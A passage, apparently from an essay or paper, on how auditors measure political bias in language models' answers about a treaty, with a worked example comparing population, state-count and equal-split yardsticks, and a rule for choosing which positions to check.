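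Auditors don't have to choose a single yardstick before they start, because they can report a result by several. Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' answers with opinion in one country, among all speakers of a language and across the world. Suppose, to simplify, that all developed countries want voluntary payments and all developing countries want compulsory ones. Developed countries have about 15% of the world's people and make up roughly a fifth of its states. An answer that gives voluntary payments 70% of the space favours developed countries whether it is measured against their share of people, their share of states or an equal split between the two positions. An answer that gives them 40% still favours developed countries by the first two measures, but favours developing countries by the third.

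The objection is much weaker against checks for errors and omissions. An auditor can check for errors against the treaty's text, which is the same for everyone, and can see whether a position appears at all without deciding how much space it deserves. The auditor still has to decide which positions to look for. For a treaty, a workable rule is to include every position that a state or bloc put in writing.
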